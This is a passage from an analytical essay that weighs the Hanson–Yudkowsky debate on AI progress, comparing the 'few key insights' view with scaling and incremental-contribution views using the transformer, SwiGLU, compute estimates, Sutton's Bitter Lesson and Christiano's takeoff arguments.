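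Backpropagation can't count towards the forecast, though, because Yudkowsky's "about ten more insights" were the ones still missing in 2011, and backpropagation had been well known since 1986. In 2008 he complained that people were still promoting neural networks as a revolutionary new idea after thirty years. The three remaining candidates all arrived within about six years of the Jane Street debate.

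One objection is that real systems also contain many smaller tricks. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn reviewed the old debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and a commenter there argued that the first system to reach some level of ability often has many hacks because its makers don't yet know which parts matter, and that people later pare them down. The commenter bet that within two or three years someone would match OpenAI's GPT-4 with very simple source code, and that "0 to 2 concrete insights" would best describe how that system differed from GPT-3, released in 2020.

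### Whether Yudkowsky predicted simple, general designs

Yudkowsky thinks events have supported his side of the argument with Hanson. He said so in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo that MIRI published. By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, which implied that nothing like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky recalled answering that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and yet they design cars. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than he had been defending and was better at generalising.

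1a3orn searched the 700-page book of the 2008 debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find this prediction. In the closest passage, Yudkowsky says that an AI could not match people at a job like biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. That claim is about how broad a capable mind must be, and it allows for a very complicated design. The estimate of ten insights also allows for a complicated design. 1a3orn points out that rockets are complicated machines even though a handful of principles is enough to steer them.

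Yudkowsky's argument from the size of the human genome, which he made at Jane Street, does imply that the design of a general mind can be short. But that is far from predicting that one plain network, trained to guess the next word, would translate, program and answer questions about history. In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before general AI arrived. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind and that he couldn't usually know such things from his model of the future. He credited Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3.

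So Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on whether one design could cover many domains, but it's generous to call this a successful forecast.

### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

Another commenter on 1a3orn's review imagined sending researchers in 2008 either a batch of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, with everything needed to run them but no papers, or *Attention Is All You Need* and some related documentation, but no chips. The commenter thought that researchers with the chips might eventually have invented the transformer, and that researchers with the paper would have made rapid progress, either on the machines they had or on better ones they bought or built once they knew what to run. In a follow-up, the commenter guessed that people in 2008 could have had a small language model such as GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, working in under a year if they also had the recipe for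 it.

The arithmetic partly supports this guess. GPT-J's developers trained it on about 400 billion word fragments, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP at six operations per weight for each fragment. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and would have needed a little over five months. The original transformer required much less computation. Its smaller version took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so thirty desktops, each performing a hundred billion operations a second, could in principle have trained it in under two weeks. But GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have taken Roadrunner ten years, and Grok 4 would have taken about 16,000 years.

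The paper would therefore probably have brought good machine translation and small language models forward by several years. Further progress would have required a great deal of new hardware, which the commenter assumes people would have built as soon as they saw the first results. They may well have done so, but that would have been a large industrial effort rather than the work of a small team.

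Sending the transformer back to 2008 would mean sending at least half a dozen ideas, most of which came from people outside the paper's team of eight. The 2017 design uses attention, dropout and residual shortcuts, all of which researchers developed for neural networks after 2008, as well as newer methods for keeping training stable.

The case of the chips looks different. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each would have matched a Roadrunner, although at lower precision. At full speed it could train AlexNet in roughly ten minutes. Anyone who thinks the chips would have been enough assumes that good ideas come easily once experiments run quickly. Krizhevsky and colleagues lend this some support, since they attributed the long wait for deep networks to too little data and computation rather than to a missing idea. The commenter assumes instead that researchers spend most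 of their time deciding what to try, writing code and analysing results, and that faster chips shorten only the wait for a run to finish. ImageNet also didn't exist until 2009, so somebody would still have had to collect and label the pictures.

Even if the paper wins, the thought experiment supports only part of the insight model. It suggests that ideas were scarce and valuable in 2008, but not that a small team could have used them to build one of today's leading models.

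### Whether an insight has to be understood

The main objection to this view is that Yudkowsky hoped for discoveries about what intelligence is, comparable to Pearl's work on causality, while deep learning's advances have mostly been designs that people tried and kept because they worked.

Yudkowsky's post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* is the clearest source for this. It appeared, as MinibearRex notes in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, on 7 December 2008, in the middle of his exchange with Hanson. In it he attacks the hope of building a mind without knowing how minds work. He wrote that someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will have trouble building a flying machine. They need the concept of lift, which explains how something can fly without being much like a bird. By this standard, an insight into intelligence would explain why a design works and what other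 designs would work too.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, later made an improvement that openly fails this test. The small network after each attention step normally multiplies a word's representation by weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second set of weights. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) replaces the first two of these steps. The new version calculates two lists of numbers from the representation, passes the first through a simple function, and multiplies the lists item by item. If the first list is (2, 0) after the function and the second is (3, 5), the product is (6, 0), so the first list acts as a gate on the second. This takes three sets of weights instead of two, so Shazeer shortened the lists from 3,072 numbers to 2,048 to keep the amount of computation the same.

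A version called SwiGLU, which uses a smooth relative of the ReLU as the simple function, reduced the error on new text from 1.677 to 1.636. That drop is several times the usual difference between runs, which Shazeer measured on shorter runs. Multiplying the lists without the function also beat the original, with an error of 1.648. He offered no explanation for these results and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

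The remark is a joke, but it also fairly describes what people knew. Six years later, SwiGLU is common in open-source language models, but Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still call the reasons it works unclear. Their partial explanation is that its gates speed up training. Gradient descent learns some patterns in the data much faster than others, and the more uneven these speeds are, the more steps it needs. For a two-layer network with random inputs, they proved that the ratio between the fastest and slowest speeds grows like n/d without gates and like n/d² with them, where n is the number of training examples and d is how many numbers each contains. If d is 100, the gates reduce the ratio by a factor on the order of 100. The proof doesn't cover full-sized transformers, but in experiments on GPT-2 and an image model, the gates also mainly sped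 up training.

Other changes that looked just as sensible made performance worse. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports tests of many variants on the same task. A close relative of SwiGLU cut the error from 1.865 to 1.807. ELU and SeLU, two other substitutes for the ReLU, raised it to 1.942 and 1.967. The Evolved Transformer, the product of an automated search for better designs, had an error of 1.890 with slightly less computation. The plain transformer did well against these variants, which gives some support to the view that a few ideas produced most of the progress. But nobody had a theory that would have predicted which changes would help.

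Yudkowsky seems to agree that the field lacks this kind of understanding. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that modern AI is grown rather than crafted, meaning that engineers understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the book's website, adds that people could understand intelligence in principle, but are so far from doing so today that they would probably have to refine or replace many of the concepts now in use. Since Yudkowsky thinks nobody has yet had the insights into intelligence that he expected, it would be odd to credit deep learning with them.

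Defenders of the view can reply that, under the 2008 definition, an insight only has to make many problems easier to solve, and nobody has to understand why it works. SwiGLU does make them slightly easier. Yudkowsky himself counted the ribosome and the learning rules of neurons as close to insights, and evolution found those without understanding anything. He also told Ngo about an imaginary textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that really work. His example of what it would contain was "use ReLUs instead of sigmoids" (the S-shaped functions used in the 1980s), which is the kind of trick AlexNet used.

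The four advances also differ in how well they were understood. Anyone who knows calculus can see why backpropagation gives the correct derivatives. The transformer's designers had good reasons to expect that attention would suit GPUs and connect distant words, though they settled the details by trial. Much of the explanation for residual networks came a year after the result. But none of these explanations shows why a network trained this way ends up able to reason or write, which is what Yudkowsky wanted explained in December 2008.

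The reply therefore works for the definition but not for the basement scenario. Deep learning looks much more like the "shallow insights" that Yudkowsky treated as the default case in 2008.

### What Yudkowsky has conceded

A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes the claim, sometimes made by critics, that Yudkowsky thought neural networks would never work. The commenter argues that he was attacking the inference that a design sharing one feature with the brain must share its intelligence. That is a fair reading of his 2008 posts, in which he also wrote that thirty years without success proved nothing in particular about neural networks. But he did expect them to stop short of where they are now. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone past the point he thought transformers would reach, and he agreed that his intuition had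 been wrong.

In his conversation with Ngo, he said he suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making the same network bigger, would not lead to general AI by itself. One reason was that GPT-3 had no setting to make it search harder, as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero did. Developers have since added such a setting to language models by training them to reason at length before answering. This took more than extra layers, so his doubt was at least partly justified.

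A second concession matters more for the insight model. In another discussion from late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalising, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. He could now imagine people scaling an AI to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he had told Hanson would be necessary for fast gains. This is close to the smooth, hardware-heavy progress that he had said in 2008 would count against him "to some degree".

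He has not conceded that the hardware was necessary. In a passage that 1a3orn quotes, he blames the reliance on compute on "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". On this view, better researchers would have needed much less. This could be true, but it is very hard to test, because however much compute people use, they might have missed a method that needs less. It also doesn't support the idea that a team in a basement could succeed. Those researchers would be human too, and if human limitations force everyone else to use enormous computers, there has to be some reason the team would be an exception.

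Yudkowsky's guesses about how much is still missing have become smaller and vaguer. In a 2023 TED talk, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". He was using the transformer as a unit for counting breakthroughs, which is the most direct support he has given to the idea that it was one of the expected insights. Two years later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares wrote that they didn't know how many jumps remained before AI would threaten human survival, or whether progress would stall for a time until somebody invented new methods.

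### How the view does on the five claims

The best evidence for this view is the generality of the advances. Attention and residual shortcuts have spread to nearly every kind of data that people train networks on, and backpropagation is universal. The view is also right that small teams found the ideas, although two of the four teams worked at Microsoft and Google, and all four built on a large published literature.

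Whether the decisive ideas are few depends on what counts as one. People arrived at four in hindsight, by picking the best-known papers. Convolution, dropout, batch normalisation, better initial weights and the original attention mechanism were each needed for at least one of the four, and including them brings the total to nine. That is still roughly in line with Yudkowsky's estimate, but counting every useful trick on the scale of SwiGLU would make the total far larger.

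If the aim is a leading model, the view fails because of the compute required. The machines of 2008 could have run the 2017 transformer, but not anything resembling today's best systems.

The view also fails on the lead that an insight was expected to give its discoverer, partly because the advances were as general as expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them, because the designs he saw at conferences were too different to share anything. Instead, as 1a3orn observes, the field converged on one kind of network, so a better transformer helps everyone who works on speech, images or text. OpenAI built its first GPT on Google's design within about a year. A defender can object that these cases don't test what happens when a team keeps its insights secret, as the Singularity Institute planned to. But none of the four teams kept its discovery secret, and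 three depended on discoveries that others had published.

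## The view that the ideas mattered only through scale

Many AI researchers think the four advances succeeded because chips got cheaper, and that cheaper chips would have produced progress with or without these particular ideas. Hanson came close to this position in 2011, a year before AlexNet, when he remarked that cheaper hardware lets people use old methods "more vigorously". He added that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent success. Others have since argued for this view in more detail.

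### Sutton, Branwen and Amodei

The best-known version of this view comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation win by a large margin in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In Sutton's account, a typical research project is too short for researchers to notice this, so they treat their computers as fixed and try to improve a program by building in what people know about the task. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but later it stops helping and may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from somebody who used far more computation for search (trying out many possible moves or answers) or for learning.

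Sutton gave four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

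Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued along similar lines about GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and a very similar design. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once people have found an architecture that scales, such as attention or convolution, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, that compute is important but people still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind.

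One of Branwen's examples shows why predicting text might lead to general abilities. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that has learned nothing about names gives "he" and "she" equal odds. This adds one bit to its error, or only 0.014 bits per character over about 70 characters. Early in training, a network reduces its error by whole bits per character by learning which letters are common. After that, much of the remaining error comes from pronouns, common sense about physical objects, and keeping track of who in a story is still alive. A small drop in error late in training can therefore reflect a large gain in ability.

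Branwen also used a scaling law that OpenAI researchers had fitted, in which the error is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives an error of 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute, the formula gives 1.24. This forecast relies on no new idea, but the researchers had fitted the formula to transformers, so it can't show that another design would have done as well.

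Dario Amodei wrote up a similar view in 2017, while at OpenAI, and called it the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Dario Amodei*). He said that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and named seven things that do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two related to keeping the numbers inside the network stable.

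### The four advances as a story about hardware

Backpropagation was widely known from 1986 but did not transform a large field until 2012. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three developers, said in a passage that Branwen quotes that "the ideas were all there". In his view, the field lacked labelled data, compute, and the conviction that combining these with existing methods would work. Hans Moravec had similarly argued in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years because it lacked adequate hardware. He expected affordable computers to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s. Powerful enough supercomputers would exist earlier, he thought, but their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. AlexNet's arrival in 2012 fits his forecast for affordable computers well, since its developers used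 a machine that Branwen estimates cost perhaps $1,500.

1a3orn, who reviewed the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in 2023, thinks the most important thing about AlexNet was that its developers wrote their code to run on GPUs. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were already more than twenty years old, but GPUs let the team train a much larger network than it otherwise could have.

On this view, the transformer also mattered only through scale. Branwen thinks that even recurrent networks would probably have worked at GPT-3's scale, and that the transformer's main advantage is efficiency. Large recurrent networks cost much more to train, and their training is harder to spread over many machines.

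Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, gives a more general reason why hardware might determine which ideas succeed. A large modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors. Running one instruction at a time wastes most of them, but running in parallel allows the chip to do tens of thousands of simple calculations or more per clock cycle. He argues that the systems that succeeded all suit such chips. He compares AI to video games, where each new generation of hardware made new kinds of game possible and programmers soon reached its limits, but no programmer will ever get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

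This is the reverse of what Yudkowsky expected. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky argued that a skilled enough designer could build general intelligence with fewer total operations than a brain needs, because a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second and a neuron only about a hundred. The transformer's designers achieved their gains by removing sequential steps. Language models that reason at length before answering have brought some of those steps back, though each step still runs through a huge parallel network.

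The growth of compute is the best evidence for the hardware view. According to 1a3orn, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this was nearly always key to better results. Eight years at that rate is 16 doublings, or roughly 65,000 times as much compute. 1a3orn concluded that this would have been extremely surprising to anyone who had believed Yudkowsky, but much less so to anyone who had believed Hanson. Even Keen Technologies, 1a3orn's example of a company that uses little compute, needed the kind of workstation that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

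That verdict seems right, although Yudkowsky hadn't ruled the outcome out. Later in the same e-book he wrote that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", but that some large agency might run its project on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. 1a3orn still thought that ideas mattered, and that the companies with the most compute in 2023 were held up mainly by the search for the right algorithms and data.

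### Three versions of the claim

"The ideas mattered only through scale" could mean that the ideas were dispensable, that they were necessary but of little use without compute, or that they were valuable only because they let people use more compute.

In several cases, extra compute couldn't make up for a missing idea, which counts against the view that the ideas were dispensable. A network without hidden units will never learn "exclusive or", however long it trains. Plain networks got worse when researchers added layers, even with three times as much training. We estimate that training a network of AlexNet's size with backpropagation takes about 20 million times less compute than it would by nudging each weight separately. Training compute grew by about the same factor from the larger 2017 transformer to Grok 4. Some alternatives waste less compute, such as nudging all the weights randomly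 at once, so the true reduction is smaller. But it is hard to see how anyone could have trained today's models without backpropagation or something nearly as efficient.

More plausibly, no particular architecture was necessary. Branwen quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whose team was surprised to find that its networks learned how to learn, whichever architecture it used. Botvinick thought this was bound to happen in any system that has a memory, learns from rewards and trains on a series of related tasks. Branwen adds that even large fully connected networks, which have neither convolution nor attention, do surprisingly well on many tasks.

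His claim about recurrent networks is less certain. They are slow to train and also have difficulty connecting distant words, and only training both designs at large scale can show how much that difficulty matters. The strong scaling hypothesis also applies only "once we find a scalable architecture", so it assumes at least one discovery. Branwen admits that when he first became interested in AI, in 2004, no general algorithms improved when simply given more compute. He summarizes what happened next as "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". On this account, the ideas were still necessary, even though they resulted from the hardware.

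The ideas did little to produce broad abilities without a lot of compute. GPT-2 and GPT-3 used nearly the same ideas, but only GPT-3, the larger model, was good at learning tasks from examples. The ideas did improve results right away on the tasks people first used them for. Residual shortcuts made a 34-layer network more accurate with almost no extra computation, and the first transformers beat translation systems that had taken more compute to train.

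Compute was also of little use without the ideas. Cannell grants that the algorithm determines whether 10²⁵ operations produce a general AI, a weather simulation or noise. If ideas and compute multiply each other's effects, their dependence on each other gives no reason to credit the hardware more.

Branwen himself weakens the case for hardware when he writes that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources and scientific budgets. If that were true, something other than hardware must have held it back. But his claim is probably an exaggeration, since the fastest supercomputer of 2008 would have needed ten years to train GPT-3.

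The remaining version, that the ideas mattered because they let people use more compute, fits the record best. Residual shortcuts made almost no difference at 18 layers but a large one at 34. Attention lets a GPU process every word of a text at once. In AlexNet, ReLUs and GPUs both sped up training enough to make a large network practical.

Some of AlexNet's other parts fit this view less well. Dropout compensated for a shortage of labelled photographs but made training longer. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that an edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture. By Sutton's argument, such knowledge should help for a while and then lose to something more general, and to some extent it has. Branwen mentions image-processing transformers that, with enough data, compete with the best specialised designs.

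### Whether Sutton's lesson counts against key insights

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the turning point came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good ...". That means is an idea, and if it works for pictures, speech and text alike, it makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, so it is a key insight in Yudkowsky's 2008 sense. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods", general ways of discovering things, and names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. A short list of very general methods is roughly what we would expect if the insight model were right.

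On this point Sutton is closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson. In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team has spent decades entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought it contained no knowledge beyond a little mathematics. Cyc is a very clear case of building in human knowledge, and language models now far surpass it. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. Hanson was right that hardware would matter a great deal, but he backed the kind of project that Sutton warns against.

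Sutton disagrees with Yudkowsky about cheap hardware, and probably also about what an insight should look like. He writes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Yudkowsky's favourite examples of insights were Bayes nets and Pearl's work on causality, which are simple ways to think about what depends on what. A follower of Sutton would probably have a program learn those dependencies instead.

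Amodei's list also allows for insights. Backpropagation makes it possible to train a large network towards any objective, and batch normalisation, the scaling of attention scores and arguably residual shortcuts keep the numbers inside it stable. Someone can agree with Amodei that such stability is one of only seven things that matter and still think that learning how to achieve it in a 152-layer network was a major discovery.

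The bitter lesson gives little help in choosing among general methods. Adding plain layers was a general method that used more computation, and it failed. The Boltzmann machine was a general learning method too, but today's systems don't use it. Researchers find out which methods scale by trying to scale them, so Sutton's cases are partly a selection of methods that turned out to work.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

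People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but in September 2025 Sutton told Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson at all (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He said that they use massive computation, but that they also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge and may run out of text to learn from. He expects systems that learn from experience, by pursuing goals and seeing what happens, to perform much better and replace them. Language models would then be another knowledge-based approach that worked for a while before better systems replaced it.

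Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always been possible but had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into that approach. When Patel brought up AlphaZero as an improvement on AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, Sutton replied that the improvement came from dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience.

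Sutton still thinks that general methods have "totally won" against systems based on hand-written knowledge. But he described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period, which needn't hold for the next 70 years. He also said that gradient descent does nothing to make a network generalise well, and that networks generalise well only because researchers tinkered until they found a design that did. If that is right, human ideas contribute more than Amodei's list suggests.

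Much of the disagreement is about what counts as building human knowledge into a system. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, on the economics site Econlib, says the lesson is that general-purpose learning at scale beats attempts to hard-code intelligence. Language models meet that standard because nobody writes their knowledge into them by hand. Sutton's standard is stricter and excludes systems that learn mainly from what people have written.

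In the February 2026 interview, Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei. He suggested that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and specially built practice tasks to learn to use Excel. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of word fragments and no human sees trillions of words, but he guessed that it wouldn't matter. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already given a human brain a lot of structure. Training might therefore have to provide some of that structure as well as what a person learns in a lifetime.

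Amodei said the practice tasks are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. He compared them with the text used to train the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and did. He said that larger runs of ordinary training on text were still bringing gains, and that reinforcement learning now brings similarly regular gains. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise by about the same amount each time developers multiply the training by a given factor.

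These curves are good evidence that scaling works with present methods, but they don't show how much compute the best possible method would need. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than any language model needs, so methods that need much less data must exist, and Amodei's reply explains why developers might do without them. None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim that methods using much less compute are possible. He also expected somebody to find them before the compute-heavy methods worked, and that now looks wrong.

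### Few and general ideas, but expensive ones

The hardware view shares two of the five component claims. On this view, only a few ideas were decisive, perhaps fewer than Yudkowsky's ten, and their generality is the main reason to believe scaling will keep working.

The view that the ideas mattered only through scale contradicts the claim that using them takes little compute. A commenter on 1a3orn's review defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a laptop can run a language model once it has been trained, even though the training takes far more compute. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky's guess was about a mind that could also learn.

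GPT-3 is the most interesting case of a small team gaining a lead. Branwen describes OpenAI as betting on a secret, which was that the scaling hypothesis was true. He estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which Google could easily have afforded, but he thought Google's researchers didn't believe in the idea. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many people scoffed at the paper when it came out and thought the training run was a colossal waste. Five months later, no other model came near GPT-3 in size. So a fairly small group did gain a lead by understanding something others didn't, much as Yudkowsky expected, except that its insight was the value of large computers.

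The lead was hard to keep because the result showed others that it could be done. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that once scientists knew this, others would build one within a few years. In 2021, other companies trained models larger than GPT-3.

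## The view that progress came from many contributions that others would soon have made

OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 lasted only about a year. If most leads are that short, it may not matter much who makes a discovery. Robin Hanson reaches this conclusion because he thinks progress consists of many small contributions, and any one team makes only a fraction of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback at OpenAI, reaches it for a different reason. He thinks that when an idea becomes valuable, many people start looking for it, so if one team misses it, another will soon find it. Hanson's argument is mostly about the size of discoveries and Christiano's is mostly about their timing, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

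### Thousands of small insights

One of Hanson's first examples in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* is Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. He led a team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. If a few insights could put a small team far ahead of everyone else, this team had a better chance than most. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

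At Jane Street, Hanson explained why teams stay close together when progress comes from many insights. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals may have thirty that it lacks, so its overall advantage is small. If there are 100 useful insights of equal size, and each of two teams has an even chance of finding each one, their totals will typically differ by only about seven. If there is just one insight, there is an even chance that one team has it and the other has nothing.

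Yudkowsky accepted most of this theory. In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, including how much depends on a few crucial design choices, how easily information leaks, and how many standards the competitors share. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, such as how different the competitors' designs are. He and Hanson mainly disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

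In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson accepted that some insights are large but said that they usually need many small ones to make them work. He gave the example of locomotives. The best locomotive available has improved since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement.

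His picture resembles a power law, in which insights become rarer by a constant factor each time their size doubles. But a power law is compatible with either side of the debate, depending on the factor. If insights twice as large are a quarter as common, they contribute half as much progress in total, and small insights account for most progress. If they are 70 percent as common, they contribute 1.4 times as much, and a few very large insights account for most of it.

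Hanson's best evidence about the size of advances comes from citations. He told AI Impacts that citations follow much the same distribution in every academic field, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. In a 2018 blog post, he had said that he could change his mind if citations to recent machine learning papers were unusually uneven, as they should be if AI advances in unusually large lumps.

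Three of the four advances look like such lumps. In *Nature*'s 2025 ranking of the century's most-cited papers, the residual networks paper came first, and the transformer and AlexNet papers were also in the top ten. Hanson's test is slightly different, because he compares each paper with the average for its field, and that average has also risen now that machine learning researchers publish so much. Citations are also a poor measure of an advance's size, since people cite famous papers out of habit.

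### GPT-4, shared designs and Cyc

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave Hanson's view some support in 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things rather than a few big ones. A commenter on 1a3orn's review of the debate objected that the main difference was much more compute, along with a lot of engineering. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3's.

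Both accounts could be true, because Altman described the number of improvements and left open their combined effect. If a hundred changes each save 1 percent of the compute, and the savings multiply, the total gain is a factor of 2.7. If each saves 4 percent, the gain is a factor of about 60, comparable to the extra compute. In practice small gains often overlap, so the actual total is probably lower.

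Hanson was largely right about shared designs. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects wrote their own code and used very little of one another's "cognitive content". Hanson answered that researchers building demonstrations can ignore everybody else, but an industry can't. Early inventors just made a car, he said, while a car industry has suppliers, filling stations and repair shops that have to fit together. AI companies have since converged on similar network architectures and shared software tools. But Yudkowsky's observation still mostly holds for content, which Hanson had expected to matter more than architecture. The leading companies each train their own models from random weights instead of buying knowledge from one another.

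Hanson's admiration for Cyc, the hand-built store of facts, counts more clearly against him. He wrote in 2008 that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Cyc's founder thought, serious AI projects should try to import Cyc's. He also expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writings. Language models learned from such writings, and Cyc played almost no part in their success. Hanson also told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that looks much less plausible now.

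The failure of Cyc doesn't refute all of Hanson's view. He thought a capable mind must contain an enormous stock of facts, skills and routines, and a language model does. He was wrong about where that stock would come from. He expected a large community to supply it piece by piece, and in a sense one did, by writing the internet. But nobody had to put the pieces into a form that machines could use, because one general training method could extract them.

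### Why valuable ideas rarely stay hidden

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in writing in 2021, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises their discussions. Christiano gave two reasons to expect few sudden jumps. A new technology usually takes a lot of work before it is worth much, and the more it is worth, the more people work on it.

An idea that would halve the cost of training is worth little while the largest training run costs $100,000, so only a few people look for anything like it. Once the largest run costs $100 million, thousands of people are looking. Somebody will probably find the idea in between, and by the time it could save $50 million, everyone will already be using it. The idea can give one company a huge advantage only if it goes undiscovered until long after it has become valuable, even though more and more people are looking.

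Christiano therefore distinguished innovations from industries. A new invention can be a big advance on what came before, but it starts as a poor prototype with little effect on the world. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then many others were building aeroplanes. He put AlexNet among the prototypes and said it had quickly changed people's views. By 2021, he thought, deep learning had become an industry, and most new ideas improved results about as much as a modest increase in model size.

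The main exception they discussed was the board game Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put AlphaZero about 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during play, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Christiano had first guessed that the program was about five years ahead, and he revised this to about ten. He attributed the jump to the fact that very few people had been trying to build better Go programs. His theory allows for big jumps in neglected fields, and image recognition with large neural networks was fairly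 neglected before 2012.

Yudkowsky doubted that competition is so thorough. He pointed to financial markets, where far more people have far stronger reasons to act early. In September 2021 stock prices fell on news about the financial troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, although Yudkowsky had been reading about them for weeks. Christiano noted that the fall was 1.5 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the larger swings in stocks more closely tied to Evergrande.

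Yudkowsky also thinks that many people can search in the wrong place. As Alexander describes his view, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, not a larger version of one that had failed. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, sometimes by 20 or even 200 people, but added that core research teams often don't work well with more than about 50, so extra money may not speed up the search.

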